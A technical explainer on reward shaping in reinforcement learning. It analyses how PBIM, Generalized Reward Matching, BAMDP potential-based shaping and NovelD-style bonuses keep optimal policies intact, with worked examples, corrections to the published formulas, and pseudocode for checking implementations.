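F_{N−1} = −(sum over n from 0 to N − 2 of γ^(n+1−N)·(B_n − B̄)).

The average is a running mean of bonuses from earlier training. In the DoorKey experiments, Forbes and colleagues calculated it over all episodes and all 16 parallel processes since the start of training.

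This is ordinary PBIM applied to the bonus B_t − B̄, so it needs no new proof. The adjusted bonus is future-agnostic as long as the original is and the mean includes no later bonuses. Before the end of the episode, the matching potential is minus the discounted sum of the adjusted bonuses still to come. Forbes and colleagues print a different potential, −U_t + B̄/(1 − γ), which gives the correct reward on every step except the last. Code that uses their reward formula directly is unaffected.

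In the four-step example, suppose B̄ is 0.583, the mean of the three bonuses. The agent then receives 0.417, −0.083 and −0.333, followed by a final reward of −0.098 instead of −2.267. The running total is 0.463 after the first step and falls to 0.098 by the last. Without normalisation, it kept growing.

Forbes and colleagues argue that normalisation makes the expected reward zero at every step, including the last. That is true if the average bonus is the same at every step, but bonuses often shrink over an episode as the agent runs out of new places to visit. Subtracting a single mean then leaves early steps with positive expected rewards and late steps with negative ones, so a smaller bias remains. Even so, in the two DoorKey settings with stronger bonuses, agents with PBIM learned to reach the goal reliably only when they used normalisation.

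### An earlier conversion and its flaw

*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) had already used a version of the identity behind PBIM. The aim was to let an expert advise an agent by rewarding particular actions. Potentials are awkward for this, even if they can depend on the action as well as the state. Suppose the expert tries to encourage one action by giving it a potential of 1 and everything else a potential of 0. Without discounting, an agent that takes the action receives 0 − 1 = −1, so the potential discourages the action the expert recommended.

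In their method, the expert specifies an advice reward A(s, a), and the agent learns a potential from it. The agent trains a second value function Φ(s, a), alongside its usual Q-function, on the negative of the advice. Once this function has settled, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γ · (expected value of Φ(s′, a′)),

where a′ is the agent's next action. After rearranging, the expected value of γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) is A(s, a). On average, the potential-based reward therefore equals the advice. Φ(s, a) is an estimate of minus the future advice rewards, just as PBIM's potential is minus the future bonuses. PBIM has no need to estimate this sum, because it uses the actual bonuses from the episode.

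A potential that depends on the action can change the ranking of actions, so the agent has to add the potential back to the Q-values before choosing. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that the agent needed to add back only the initial potential, since it was the only term left after telescoping. If Φ started at zero everywhere, the agent could use its Q-values as they were.

One test used a 20-by-20 grid, with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. The advice gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down. When this advice was added directly to the task reward, agents found a way to collect it repeatedly and got worse at reaching the goal over time. Agents given the converted advice learned considerably faster than agents given no advice. The method also did best in a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

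Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in the proof, and published a journal version of their work in 2022. The telescoping argument had started at time 0, so its result was valid only for the agent's first action. For an action at time t, the sum starts at t and leaves the potential as it stands at that time:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ_t(s, a).

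By then, Φ_t is no longer zero. It estimates the negative of the future advice rewards, so −Φ_t(s, a) favours actions that lead to more of them. The method's other property implies the same problem, because if the converted reward equals the advice on average, an agent with accurate values ranks its actions as it would if it received the advice directly. The problem may not have appeared in the grid test because the advice pointed towards the goal and training lasted only 100 episodes.

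Behboudian and colleagues therefore tested bad advice. In a 2-by-2 grid with γ = 0.3, their agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, while the expert gave it 1 for every move away from the goal. From a cell next to the goal, finishing earns 1, but moving away and back forever would earn 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + …, or about 1.10. Agents using the 2015 conversion did not converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration at the start of training did not help.

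Adding the current potential Φ_t(s, a) back to the Q-values before each choice corrected the error, and agents found the best route despite the bad advice. But with good advice, they learned more slowly than agents without advice. Positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative during training. The correction uses the latest value of Φ, while the Q-values reflect rewards based on earlier, less negative values. The correction therefore subtracts more than the advice has added, and recommended actions look worse than they should.

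The 2015 conversion would suit exploration bonuses poorly even without this flaw. Forbes and colleagues point out that it relies on the second value function converging, which requires a reward that depends only on the current step. A novelty bonus keeps changing, so there may be no fixed function to learn.

Behboudian and colleagues proposed Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES) instead. The agent still learns Φ from the advice, but it learns its Q-values from the task reward alone. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

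Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a),

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. Here C is a constant that the designer chooses. From then on the advice has no direct effect on the agent's choices. In the 2-by-2 grid, PIES found the best route with bad advice and learned slightly faster than an agent without advice when the advice was good. Of the values Behboudian and colleagues tried, C = 5 worked best with the bad advice and C = 50 with the good, so choosing the schedule well requires some idea of how far to trust the advice.

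## Choosing when each bonus is deducted

PBIM deducts all the bonuses at the last step of the episode, but its proof also holds if some or all of the deductions come earlier. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which Forbes and colleagues introduced in their longer paper on PBIM, lets the designer choose when to deduct each bonus, whether one step later, ten steps later, at the end of the episode or in instalments. The timing doesn't change the optimal policies, but it affects how long the bonus guides the agent and what the agent wrongly learns in the meantime.

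### The matching function

A matching function m(t, t′) sets the schedule. It gives the share of the bonus from step t′ that the program deducts at step t. In an episode with steps 0 to N − 1, the converted reward is

F_t = B_t − (sum over t′ from 0 to t of γ^(t′−t)·B_t′·m(t, t′)).

As in PBIM, each deduction grows by a factor of 1/γ for every step since the agent received the bonus.

Forbes and colleagues impose two conditions. The shares of any one bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, so that the program deducts each bonus exactly once in total:

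sum over t from t′ to N − 1 of m(t, t′) = 1.

And the program must never deduct a bonus before paying it:

m(t, t′) = 0 whenever t′ > t.

If the shares added up to less than 1, the agent would keep part of the bonus and could still gain by seeking it. If they added up to more than 1, the agent would lose reward by exploring. Deducting a bonus in advance would make an early reward depend on later actions, the same fault that rules out empowerment bonuses.

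Together, the conditions require the last bonus to be deducted on the step it is given, because there is no later step. So m(N − 1, N − 1) must be 1, and the agent doesn't receive that bonus under any schedule.

The conditions allow the program to deduct half of a bonus on the next step and the other half at the end. Forbes and colleagues tested only schedules that deduct each bonus all at once.

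### A fixed delay

Their schedules depend on a single number, the delay D. The program deducts each bonus D steps after paying it, or on the last step if that comes sooner. Before the last step, the reward is therefore B_t for the first D steps and

F_t = B_t − B_{t−D}/γ^D

after that. On the last step, the program deducts everything still outstanding.

Take the four-step episode with γ = 0.9 again, with bonuses of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2. The agent receives these rewards:

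| Delay | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversion | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| D = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D = 1 | 1 | −0.611 | −0.306 | −0.278 |
| D = 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.985 | −0.895 |
| D = 3 or more (PBIM) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −2.267 |

With D = 1, the agent receives 0.5 at step 1 and loses 1/0.9 = 1.111 for the step 0 bonus, for a net reward of −0.611. The four rewards, discounted to step 0, sum to 1 − 0.55 − 0.2475 − 0.2025 = 0. The other converted rows also have a discounted total of zero. A delay of zero is safe, but it removes the bonus altogether and so gives the agent no extra incentive to explore.

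The matching function that Forbes and colleagues print for these schedules has an off-by-one error. They set m(t, t′) to 1 if t − t′ = D, or if t = N − 1 and t′ > N − D. On the last step, this deducts the bonus from step N − 1 − D and those from step N − D + 1 onward, but not the one from step N − D. In the example with D = 1, the omitted bonus is the last one, 0.2, so the discounted total would be 0.146 instead of zero, and the agent would gain by ending the episode somewhere novel. Replacing t′ > N − D with t′ ≥ N − D corrects the error.

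The paper's formula for the reward itself deducts the missing bonus correctly, but its rule for the first D steps also covers the last step of any episode that lasts D steps or fewer. A program must therefore check for the last step before applying that rule, or an agent that finishes the task within D steps will keep all its bonuses.

### The potential is what remains to be deducted

The proof that every schedule preserves the optimal policies becomes short with the right potential. Let C_t be the amount outstanding at the start of step t. It consists of the bonuses the agent has already received, minus any shares already deducted, with each remaining amount multiplied by 1/γ for every step since payment. In PBIM, this is the running total from the previous section. Under any schedule, it changes by the rule

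C_{t+1} = (C_t + F_t)/γ,

which rearranges to

F_t = γC_{t+1} − C_t.

This is potential-based form, with C as the potential. The balance is zero at the start, when the agent has received nothing, and zero at the end, when the program has deducted every bonus. From step t onward, the telescoping sum leaves −C_t, so

Q′ = Q − C_t.

If the bonus is future-agnostic, the agent's next action cannot change C_t, and the ranking of actions stays the same. In the example with D = 1, the successive balances are 0, 1.111, 0.556, 0.278 and 0.

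Forbes and colleagues construct a more complicated potential that includes future bonuses and an arbitrary constant. If the constant is zero, the future bonuses cancel and only C_t remains.

With D = 1, the balance is always the previous bonus divided by γ. Suppose the bonus is the RND error w of the state the agent enters, stored on arrival. After the first step, the converted reward is then

w(s′) − w(s)/γ = [γw(s′) − w(s)]/γ.

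Apart from the factor 1/γ, the shortest useful delay is the same as the shortcut of using novelty itself as the potential, so it rewards the agent for moving towards novelty and penalises it for moving away. Longer delays keep more of the original bonus intact, at least until the deductions arrive.

Forbes and colleagues define GRM for tasks with episodes, and the first matching condition refers to a last step. But a fixed delay of D steps would also work in a task that never ends. The balance would never contain more than D bonuses, so if the bonuses are bounded, its discounted value would shrink to zero. PBIM has no version for endless tasks because it deducts nothing until the episode ends.

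### How much the family includes

Forbes and colleagues also claim the converse, that GRM can express every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies. Their proof starts with such a reward and picks any schedule. It then works forward through the episode to find a bonus that would produce the reward under that schedule. With D = 1, for example, the bonus at each step is

B_t = F_t + B_{t−1}/γ.

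For a general schedule, the calculation divides by 1 − m(t, t), so the proof requires m(t, t) to differ from 1 at every step. But the matching conditions force m(t, t) to equal 1 on the last step. The construction therefore fails on that step, and the theorem as printed is slightly too strong.

If the starting state has a potential of 5 and the final potential is set to zero, as Grześ recommends, the shaping rewards have a discounted total of −5, whereas GRM rewards always total zero. Adding 5 to the reward on the first step removes this difference. The agent can't influence that amount, because it depends only on where the episode starts. The construction with D = 1 then works through the last step, because a total of zero makes the last reward equal to the deduction that the schedule requires.

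The reward must also be future-agnostic, and its total must be the same in every run from a given start. The boundary condition for policy invariance fixes only the average of that total. For example, a coin toss that adds 1 or −1 on the last step would not change the optimal policies, but no GRM schedule could produce it. Under these conditions, the two classes are the same apart from amounts the agent cannot control.

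The equivalence doesn't cover every reward that preserves the optimal policies. A bonus too small to change how any actions rank also preserves them, even though its total depends on what the agent does. Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), which Forbes and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses optimality-preserving rewards outside the GRM family.

The theorem also doesn't help a designer pick a schedule, and Forbes and colleagues say they have no general rule for choosing one. But it does mean that PBIM's limit applies to every schedule, so the bonus guides the agent only until the agent learns about the deductions.

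### How long the guidance lasts

The reward horizon helps in reasoning about that period. *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) defines it as the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. More exactly, a task has a reward horizon of H if, in every state that some near-optimal policy visits, an action that looks nearly best over the next H steps is also nearly best for the whole task. With a horizon of one, a single reward is enough to choose well. In the Doom map with no bonus, an agent in the farthest room must look about 350 steps ahead to have any rewards to compare.

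Learning over a long horizon takes a lot of experience because the number of possible futures grows quickly with the horizon's length. With four actions and no randomness, there are four one-step plans but more than a million ten-step plans. *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) describes a learning algorithm for which the amount of experience required grows exponentially with the reward horizon but does not depend on the total number of states.

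Laud therefore wants shaping rewards to shorten the horizon. His ideal reward, which he calls opportunity value, measures how much better the new state is than the old one. It reduces the horizon to one and preserves the optimal policy. A potential equal to the optimal values had this effect at the junction in the Doom map.

Forbes and colleagues use "extending the horizon" to mean only lengthening the delay before the agent discovers that a bonus is worthless. Suppose an agent compares actions by adding up the rewards of the next h steps. If h is at most D, the sum includes the bonus but not its deduction, so novelty looks valuable. If h is greater than D, the sum includes both and they cancel.

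In DoorKey, waiting one step gives a bonus of 0.01, with γ = 0.995. With D = 1, the program deducts 0.01005 on the next step, so an agent that looks two steps ahead calculates no net gain from the bonus. PBIM makes the deduction at the end of the episode, so if that is 40 steps later, the same agent would still calculate a gain from waiting.

Most agents learn their values gradually. Suppose an agent repeats the same route and updates the value of each step using only the reward and the estimated value of the next step. The deduction lowers the value of the step where it happens on the first pass, the value of the step before that on the second pass, and so on. It takes D + 1 passes to reach the action that earned the bonus, or 11 passes when D = 10. Methods that learn from longer stretches of experience need fewer passes, but the deduction must still propagate back through more steps when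 the delay is longer.

Choosing the delay therefore means balancing PBIM's two risks. With a short delay, the bonuses may stop guiding the agent before it has found the goal, while a long delay prolongs its detours to collect them.

Laud's theory does not support long delays in themselves. If the aim is accurate feedback about the task, an early bonus with a late deduction is misleading. The argument of Forbes and colleagues holds only if novelty tends to lead towards the task reward. If it leads elsewhere, as with the red circles that Chen and colleagues placed away from the goal, a longer delay keeps the agent in the wrong place. The best delay also depends on how quickly each agent learns and how far it has to travel, so it has to be found by experiment. In the DoorKey tests, a delay of ten steps gave the most consistent results.

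The size of the deductions also limits how long the delay can be. With γ = 0.99, the deduction is 1.01 times the bonus for D = 1, 1.11 times for D = 10, 2.7 times for D = 100 and about 23,000 times for D = 1,000. Each deduction cancels its bonus after discounting, but the agent has to learn from the undiscounted numbers.

### The bias at D = 1

A delay of one step avoids the huge final penalty of PBIM, since the balance never exceeds one bonus divided by γ. It has a different bias, which comes from comparing each bonus with the one just before it. An agent usually stays in the same area from one step to the next, so the two bonuses are often similar. If both are about b, the reward is

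F_t ≈ b − b/γ = −((1 − γ)/γ)·b.

This small penalty is largest where the novelty is greatest. Suppose the agent in the Doom map gets a bonus of 0.1 per step in a familiar corridor and 0.5 in a new room, with γ = 0.99. On entering the room, it receives 0.5 − 0.1/0.99 = 0.399. It then loses 0.005 per step in the room, compared with 0.001 per step in the corridor. When it returns to the corridor, it loses 0.405.

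The theorem implies that these penalties can't make leaving the room any better or worse than staying. If the agent leaves at once and spends the next step in the corridor, the shaping rewards are worth −0.405 − 0.99 × 0.001 = −0.406. If it stays for one more step and then leaves, they are worth −0.005 − 0.99 × 0.405 = −0.406. The penalty for staying exactly offsets the benefit of postponing the larger penalty for leaving. But an agent that has not yet learned the penalty for leaving sees only that it loses more reward per step in the new room than in the corridor. It may therefore leave the new room too soon, even though that is where it most needs to explore.

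Forbes and colleagues expect this bias to do more damage when γ is close to 1, since the agent then gives more weight to a long stay in a novel area. However, the penalty per step at γ = 0.995 is half what it is at γ = 0.99, and the discounted penalties over an endless stay add up to −b/γ, which is nearly the same in both cases. Their explanation may still be right for an agent that is partway through learning, but it doesn't follow from the size of the bias alone.

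Normalisation replaces each bonus with its difference from the average, B̄. With D = 1, the reward in an area of steady novelty becomes

F_t ≈ ((1 − γ)/γ)·(B̄ − b).

If the average bonus is 0.3, the agent now loses 0.002 per step in the new room and gains 0.002 per step in the corridor. Forbes and colleagues say that normalisation cuts the bias against novel areas by an order of magnitude. The penalty itself does shrink that much if the local bonus is close to the average, but the difference between the two areas is still 0.004 per step, because normalisation adds the same amount to both.

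Normalisation changes whether the agent loses or gains reward by staying where it is. Without it, the agent loses a little reward in every area with a steady bonus. With it, the agent gains a little in areas of below-average novelty, so it can collect small rewards by staying in the middle of a familiar region. Forbes and colleagues point out that this discourages exploration when the nearest novel area is several steps away, because the agent has to cross the gap before it receives the larger reward for entering somewhere new. In DoorKey, whether the normalised or unnormalised version was better depended on the setting.

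A longer delay gives the agent more time to look around a room before it starts losing reward for staying there. With D = 10 and no normalisation, an agent that enters the same room after a long walk down the corridor receives about 0.389 on each of its first ten steps there, compared with 0.399 once with D = 1. From the eleventh step, however, it loses 0.053 per step, about ten times as much as with D = 1.

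## Using accumulated knowledge as the potential

PBIM and GRM start from a bonus and compute the deductions that cancel it, whereas *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) starts from the potential. The potential is a measure of what the agent has learned, such as the number of places it has visited, and the agent's bonus is the discounted change in that measure. The paper extends the 1999 theorem from potentials on states to potentials on everything the agent has experienced.

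### Learning as a decision problem

The extension relies on the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), which treats learning as the task. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it has a prior probability for each one it might face. The state combines the agent's current situation s_t with its history h_t, which contains every state, action and reward so far. After each step, the history grows and the agent updates its probabilities. The expected reward of an action is an average over the environments still possible.

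A policy for this process chooses an action for every combination of situation and history, so it specifies how the agent responds to each discovery. This makes it a complete learning algorithm. A Bayes-optimal algorithm has the highest expected return over the agent's whole life, including the time it spends learning.

Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating there earns 21 per step, and moving between the weed and a nearby bush costs 5. Eating at the bush earns 150 per step with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. If the caterpillar instead goes to the bush, takes one bite and returns if there is no food, its expected return is

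−5 + 0.95 · [0.1 · 3,000 + 0.9 · (0 − 0.95 · 5 + 0.95² · 420)] ≈ 600.

The trip is worthwhile because the caterpillar can change its plan. If it had to stay at the bush whatever it found, the expected return would be only 280. Many standard learning algorithms effectively make this comparison because they look for the best fixed policy under their current beliefs, without accounting for what they will learn later. They therefore undervalue exploration, and a bonus can compensate for this.

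But more exploration isn't always better. With γ = 0.5, going to the bush is worth about 14 and staying on the weed is worth 42, so a Bayes-optimal caterpillar never finds out whether the bush has food.

### Information and opportunity

Let V*(s, h) be the best expected return from situation s with history h, and h₀ the history at the start. Lidayan and colleagues split this value in two:

V*(s, h) = [V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)] + V*(s, h₀).

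The last term is the value of opportunity, which is what the situation would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing. The difference in brackets is the value of information, the amount that the agent's experience adds.

A bonus tends to help if it rises with the value of information or the value of opportunity. Visit counts and prediction errors are meant to track the first, while a reward for approaching a known goal tracks the second. Information from random television channels has no value because it can't improve the agent's later decisions. RND would still keep giving the agent a bonus for watching a television with an endless supply of different pictures, even though they teach it nothing useful.

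The same analysis applies to penalties for surprise. They lower the estimated value of unpredictable situations, which helps a driverless taxi keep away from erratic drivers. But if the measure of surprise includes the changing adverts in Times Square, the taxi will detour around a safe area.

This diagnosis is mostly qualitative, because calculating the two values exactly would require solving the BAMDP. The definition also allows information to have a negative value. At the bush, the caterpillar's prospects are worth 637 before its first bite and 394 if it finds no food. The value of information is −243 in that case, even though the discovery lets it go back to the weed. If it finds food, the value of information is +2,363, and the average over both outcomes is about +18. A count of discoveries never falls, so it can only approximate the value of information.

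### Paying for the change in knowledge

A BAMDP potential-based shaping function, or BAMPF, is an added reward of the form

F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}),

where φ assigns a number to each history and h_{t−1} is the history without its latest step. Almost any measure of knowledge or novelty can serve as φ, although some guarantees restrict the choice.

Suppose φ is the number of distinct states the agent has visited, and that number is n before the next step. Entering a new state pays γ(n + 1) − n, and entering a familiar one pays γn − n. With γ = 0.99, the rewards are:

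| States visited so far | Reward for a new state | Reward for a familiar state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| 50 | 0.49 | −0.50 |
| 99 | 0 | −0.99 |
| 500 | −4.01 | −5.00 |

The reward for reaching a new state is always 0.99 higher than for reaching a familiar one, but both rewards fall as the agent's knowledge grows. When nothing is left to discover, the agent receives a penalty of (1 − γ)n at every step, whatever it does.

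The designer can offset this penalty by subtracting a constant c from the potential, which raises every reward by (1 − γ)c. In theory, this shift makes no difference in an endless task. But Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which it improved potential-based shaping for agents that used neural networks.

### An exact guarantee for learning algorithms

The first theorem of Lidayan and colleagues concerns meta-reinforcement learning, in which an outer program, the meta-learner, searches for a good learning algorithm. It tries each candidate algorithm on environments drawn from the prior and adjusts the algorithm to increase the return. The meta-learner receives the shaping rewards, while the agent running the candidate algorithm receives only the task rewards.

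If φ is bounded, the shaping rewards over an agent's infinite lifetime telescope to −φ(h₀), which is the same for every algorithm. An algorithm that is optimal with the BAMPF is therefore Bayes-optimal for the task. Like the 1999 result, this one extends to near-optimal algorithms and has a converse. An added reward that is not a BAMPF will make the wrong algorithm optimal in at least one setting.

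Lidayan and colleagues tested this on a gambling problem with two arms, which pay out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The agent has ten pulls to find and use the better arm. Without shaping, the meta-learner at first produced agents that switched arms too often, and it corrected this only slowly. The researchers therefore set φ to the number of times the agent had pulled whichever arm paid out first. Over ten runs, the meta-learner found good strategies sooner with this BAMPF and still converged to the optimal strategy.

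When the researchers used the pull count as the bonus, the agents kept pulling the first arm that gave a reward, even if it was the worse arm. The comparison is harsh because the bonus grows with each pull and can reach 10, while the task reward is at most 1 per pull. But the BAMPF used the same count at the same scale and caused no lasting harm.

### A weaker guarantee for ordinary agents

Most agents learn a policy for a single task over many episodes. Their history continues from one episode to the next, so φ carries over as well. If an episode starts at training step t and lasts N steps, its shaping rewards add up to

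γ^N φ(h_{t+N}) − φ(h_t).

The first term favours policies that leave the agent with more knowledge at the end of the episode. Grześ would remove it by setting the final potential to zero. Lidayan and colleagues keep it and instead require that the potential φ have an upper limit and never fall during training. The number of distinct states visited meets both conditions in a finite environment.

A potential of this kind has to level off, so for any small ε there is a training step after which φ never rises by as much as ε again. From then on, a policy that maximises the shaped return earns within ε of the best possible task return. Before then, the bonus can still favour worse policies, and the theorem gives no estimate of how long this period lasts.

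The theorem also requires the agent to be following the policy in question. Suppose the agent has 100 levers to choose from and stops experimenting after trying 60. Its potential stops rising, but a policy that tried the other 40 might still have a higher shaped return. So the theorem does not cover every policy that would be optimal with the bonus at that point. Bahrpeyma therefore describes the result as eventual and approximate, and warns that a guarantee for a process that includes the learner's history does not automatically apply to the original environment.

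All episodes must also have the same length. Once φ levels off, it acts like a positive constant final potential, which rewards the agent for ending early. If an episode ends early, the program has to give the agent the remaining shaping rewards all at once. It can do this by multiplying the final potential by γ once for each remaining step.

One experiment used a task without episodes, in which one of 100 levers gave a reward of 10 and the others gave nothing. φ was the number of levers the agent had tried, and γ was 0.9. Over 32 runs, agents with the BAMPF tried more levers on average than agents that relied on random actions, and they still learned to pull the right lever every time. Once an agent has tried all 100 levers, the BAMPF adds −10 to the reward for every pull. The right lever then gives a net reward of 0 and the others give −10, so the right lever is still better by 10. A bonus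 for varied behaviour made agents alternate between the right lever and others.

The other main experiment used Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to climb a hill but must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Each step earns −1, and the episode ends at the goal or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues tried three ways of rewarding displacement, the car's distance from the lowest point of the valley, with ten runs each:

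- A direct bonus of 4 times the displacement led agents to avoid the goal. With a displacement above 0.25, the bonus exceeds the cost of the step, so reaching the goal ends a profitable episode.
- With the current displacement as an ordinary state potential, the best policy was safe but agents learned no faster. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the penalties for rolling back may be to blame, since the car has to roll back to build up speed.
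- With the greatest displacement so far as a history potential, agents learned to reach the goal sooner. Rolling back doesn't lower this potential.

The program moved the potential only halfway towards each new record displacement, because the car sometimes got far by luck before it could do so reliably. It also kept the record from one episode to the next. The result shows that a potential defined on the history can help where a similar one defined on the state doesn't. But the designers already knew that getting further up the slopes was useful, and a general novelty bonus doesn't have such knowledge built in.

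### Converting curiosity

A prediction error can't serve directly as the potential under the second theorem, because it rises when the agent looks at the television and falls when it looks away. An agent could gain by ending each episode in front of the screen. Lidayan and colleagues therefore split curiosity into two potentials and add the resulting rewards.

The first potential is a model's error on the current state, which measures how unfamiliar the state is. The program can update this model between episodes but keeps it fixed during each one. The second potential is the best accuracy the agent's dynamics model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions, smoothed in the same way as the car's record. This potential never falls, and watching television can't raise it forever.

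The test environment was a row of eight states with a reward at the far end. In two states near the start, the agent could watch television, which moved it at random between the two. The dynamics model mispredicted about half of these moves, so with η = 4 the original curiosity bonus averaged about 1 per step of watching. With η at 4 or higher, agents with this bonus reliably chose the television over the reward. Over 20 runs, agents with the converted bonus found the reward sooner than agents with no bonus and did not get stuck at the television.

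That the agent avoids fixation follows from the form of the reward, but its faster learning is weaker evidence because Lidayan and colleagues set the first potential by hand. They set it to 0 in the starting state, 1 in the next three and 3 in the rest, so it pointed towards the reward, which a potential based on a trained network's errors might not do.

### Whether knowledge should reset

PBIM and the rest of GRM can also be written as BAMPFs. Their potential is the balance of bonuses still to be deducted, which depends only on the history if the program computes each bonus from past experience. This balance returns to zero at the end of every episode, whereas the knowledge potentials in the lever and car experiments persist.

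Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling everything at the end of an episode when the potential represents knowledge, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next episode. They did reset the potential in the two-arm problem, where each agent's life ended after ten pulls and its knowledge had no further use.

The reset nevertheless gives PBIM its stronger guarantee for ordinary agents, preserving the optimal policies exactly in every episode even if the bonus never fades. Resetting a lifetime count would give the same protection but require a large penalty. An agent that knew 500 states would lose 500 on the last step of each episode, even if it had discovered nothing new. Omitting the reset avoids this penalty, but the agent's policy is then protected only approximately, and only once φ has levelled off.

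After that point, a BAMPF no longer guides exploration, because it gives every action the same reward. An episodic count converted with PBIM doesn't fade like this. This matters if the map changes every episode and the agent has to search it afresh. A lifetime measure may already have stopped rewarding search, or it may count every map as new and never level off, in which case the second theorem doesn't apply.

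### Clipped novelty differences

A potential that can fall must produce negative rewards, and some methods remove them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, the forerunner of NovelD, start from the bonus max(1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), 0), where N counts visits over the whole of training. Suppose the agent has visited a corridor 10 times and a room twice, so their novelties are 0.1 and 0.5. Ignoring discounting and the small changes in the counts, a trip into the room and back pays:

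With penalties: (0.5 − 0.1) + (0.1 − 0.5) = 0

Clipped at zero: (0.5 − 0.1) + 0 = 0.4

Undiscounted potential-based rewards cancel around any loop, as in Klassen's row of positions, so no potential on these states can produce the clipped version. Zhang and colleagues clip the difference to avoid penalising the agent for returning to familiar places. They acknowledge that agents may then go back and forth, so both methods reward only first visits in an episode. The agent can then collect the 0.4 only once per episode. A detour through the room still gives more reward than walking past, but this distortion fades as the room becomes familiar.

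NovelD replaces the counts with the RND error w and gives a bonus of w(s′) − αw(s), again clipped at zero. In *NovelD*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues got their best results with α = 0.5. Even without clipping, this bonus would not be potential-based, because that requires α = 1/γ, which is slightly more than 1. With α = 0.5, the agent receives a bonus of 0.5b for each step between new states of equal novelty b.

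Clipping at zero also worked best among the thresholds they tried. But in one test without clipping, the penalties for returning to familiar states did not prevent broad exploration. The agent could choose between four corridors, 40, 10, 30 and 10 steps long. Over four runs, unclipped NovelD visited them an average of 27,000, 23,000, 31,000 and 26,000 times. RND visited the second corridor about 70,000 times and the fourth about 26,000 times, but each of the longer two only about 200 times. The test had no task reward, so it couldn't show how the penalties affect learning a task.

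Clipping matters much less if the measure of knowledge never falls. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) describes agents that explore graphical software interfaces and receive a reward of 1 whenever an action runs code that no earlier action has run. The record of covered code carries over between episodes, so repeating a loop adds no reward. The reward is not exactly potential-based, because it is 1 however much new code an action runs. But the program contains a limited amount of code, so the total bonus over training is limited too.

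## Implementing a conversion and testing that it holds

One short program can implement both PBIM and the fixed-delay versions of GRM, because PBIM is the case where the delay D is at least as long as the episode.

Most deep reinforcement learning agents train a critic, a network that estimates the value of each state. Agents with RND often have one critic for the task reward and another for the bonus, and the deductions must use the bonus critic's discount factor even if the task critic has a different one. Forbes and colleagues used two critics in Montezuma's Revenge, with a discount factor of 0.99 for the bonus.

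```
γ = discount factor of the bonus critic
b = empty list

for t = 0, 1, 2, ... until the episode ends:
    take an action and receive the task reward R
    compute the bonus, clip and scale it, and store it as b[t]

    if this is the last step:
        F = −(sum over i from max(0, t−D) to t−1 of b[i] / γ^(t−i))
    else if t < D:
        F = b[t]
    else:
        F = b[t] − b[t−D] / γ^D

    give R and F to the learner
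```

For a normalised conversion, the program subtracts the running average of earlier bonuses from b[t] before storing it. If several copies of the game run in parallel, each needs its own list of stored bonuses. The program must also keep the list when the learner pauses mid-episode for an update.

A running balance, updated as C ← (C + F)/γ, would give the same final deduction without a list. But each division by γ enlarges earlier rounding errors. At γ = 0.99, an error grows by a factor of more than 500 million over 2,000 steps. With a short delay and 32-bit numbers, the errors could exceed the deductions.

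The four-step episode used earlier to compare delays makes a good first test, because the program should reproduce each converted row of that table.

### The zero-total check

The converted rewards in an episode, discounted to its start, must add up to zero, apart from rounding. A designer can log this total for every episode with almost no extra work. This check exposes errors in the formula, including the wrong exponent and the off-by-one matching function in the papers by Forbes and colleagues.

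The check should use the rewards the learner trains on, after all other processing, and the discount factor from the critic's settings. A check inside the conversion code would miss any later changes to the rewards.

In long episodes the total is a weak test, because discounting hides late faults. At γ = 0.99, a missing deduction of 1 at step 1,000 changes the total by only 0.00004. A stronger version works backwards and tests every step:

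```
G = 0
for t = last step down to 0:
    G = F[t] + γ·G
    owed = sum over i from max(0, t−D) to t−1 of b[i] / γ^(t−i)
    report an error unless G + owed is close to 0
```

Here G is the value of the remaining converted rewards, which should equal the negative of the outstanding balance. At step 0 the balance is zero, so G is the ordinary total.

Neither version detects a bonus that depends on later actions, because the program deducts whatever value it stored. The designer can test for this with two recorded episodes that are identical up to some step and then differ. If the program starts from the same network weights and running averages for each episode, it should compute exactly the same bonuses for the shared part.

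### Clipping and rescaling

Bahrpeyma points out that a program may fail to meet the assumptions of a correct proof, and reviews how normalisation, bootstrapping and replay can violate them. Forbes and colleagues did not measure these violations in PBIM or GRM, but the size of each can be calculated from the formulas.

If the learner clips every reward to between −1 and 1, as is common in Atari games, the final reward of −2.267 in the four-step PBIM example becomes −1, and the discounted total rises from 0 to 0.92. The agent keeps more than half the value of its bonuses. In the logs, the total is positive and grows with the bonuses collected, while the final rewards stay at −1. Clipping the bonuses before the conversion is harmless because the program then deducts the clipped amounts.

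In Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues did not clip the task reward, because clipping would remove the difference between a reward of 1,000 and one of 2,000 and so might change the best policy. Instead, they divided all task rewards by 1,000, which preserves the ranking of policies. Without this scaling, their agents performed significantly worse.

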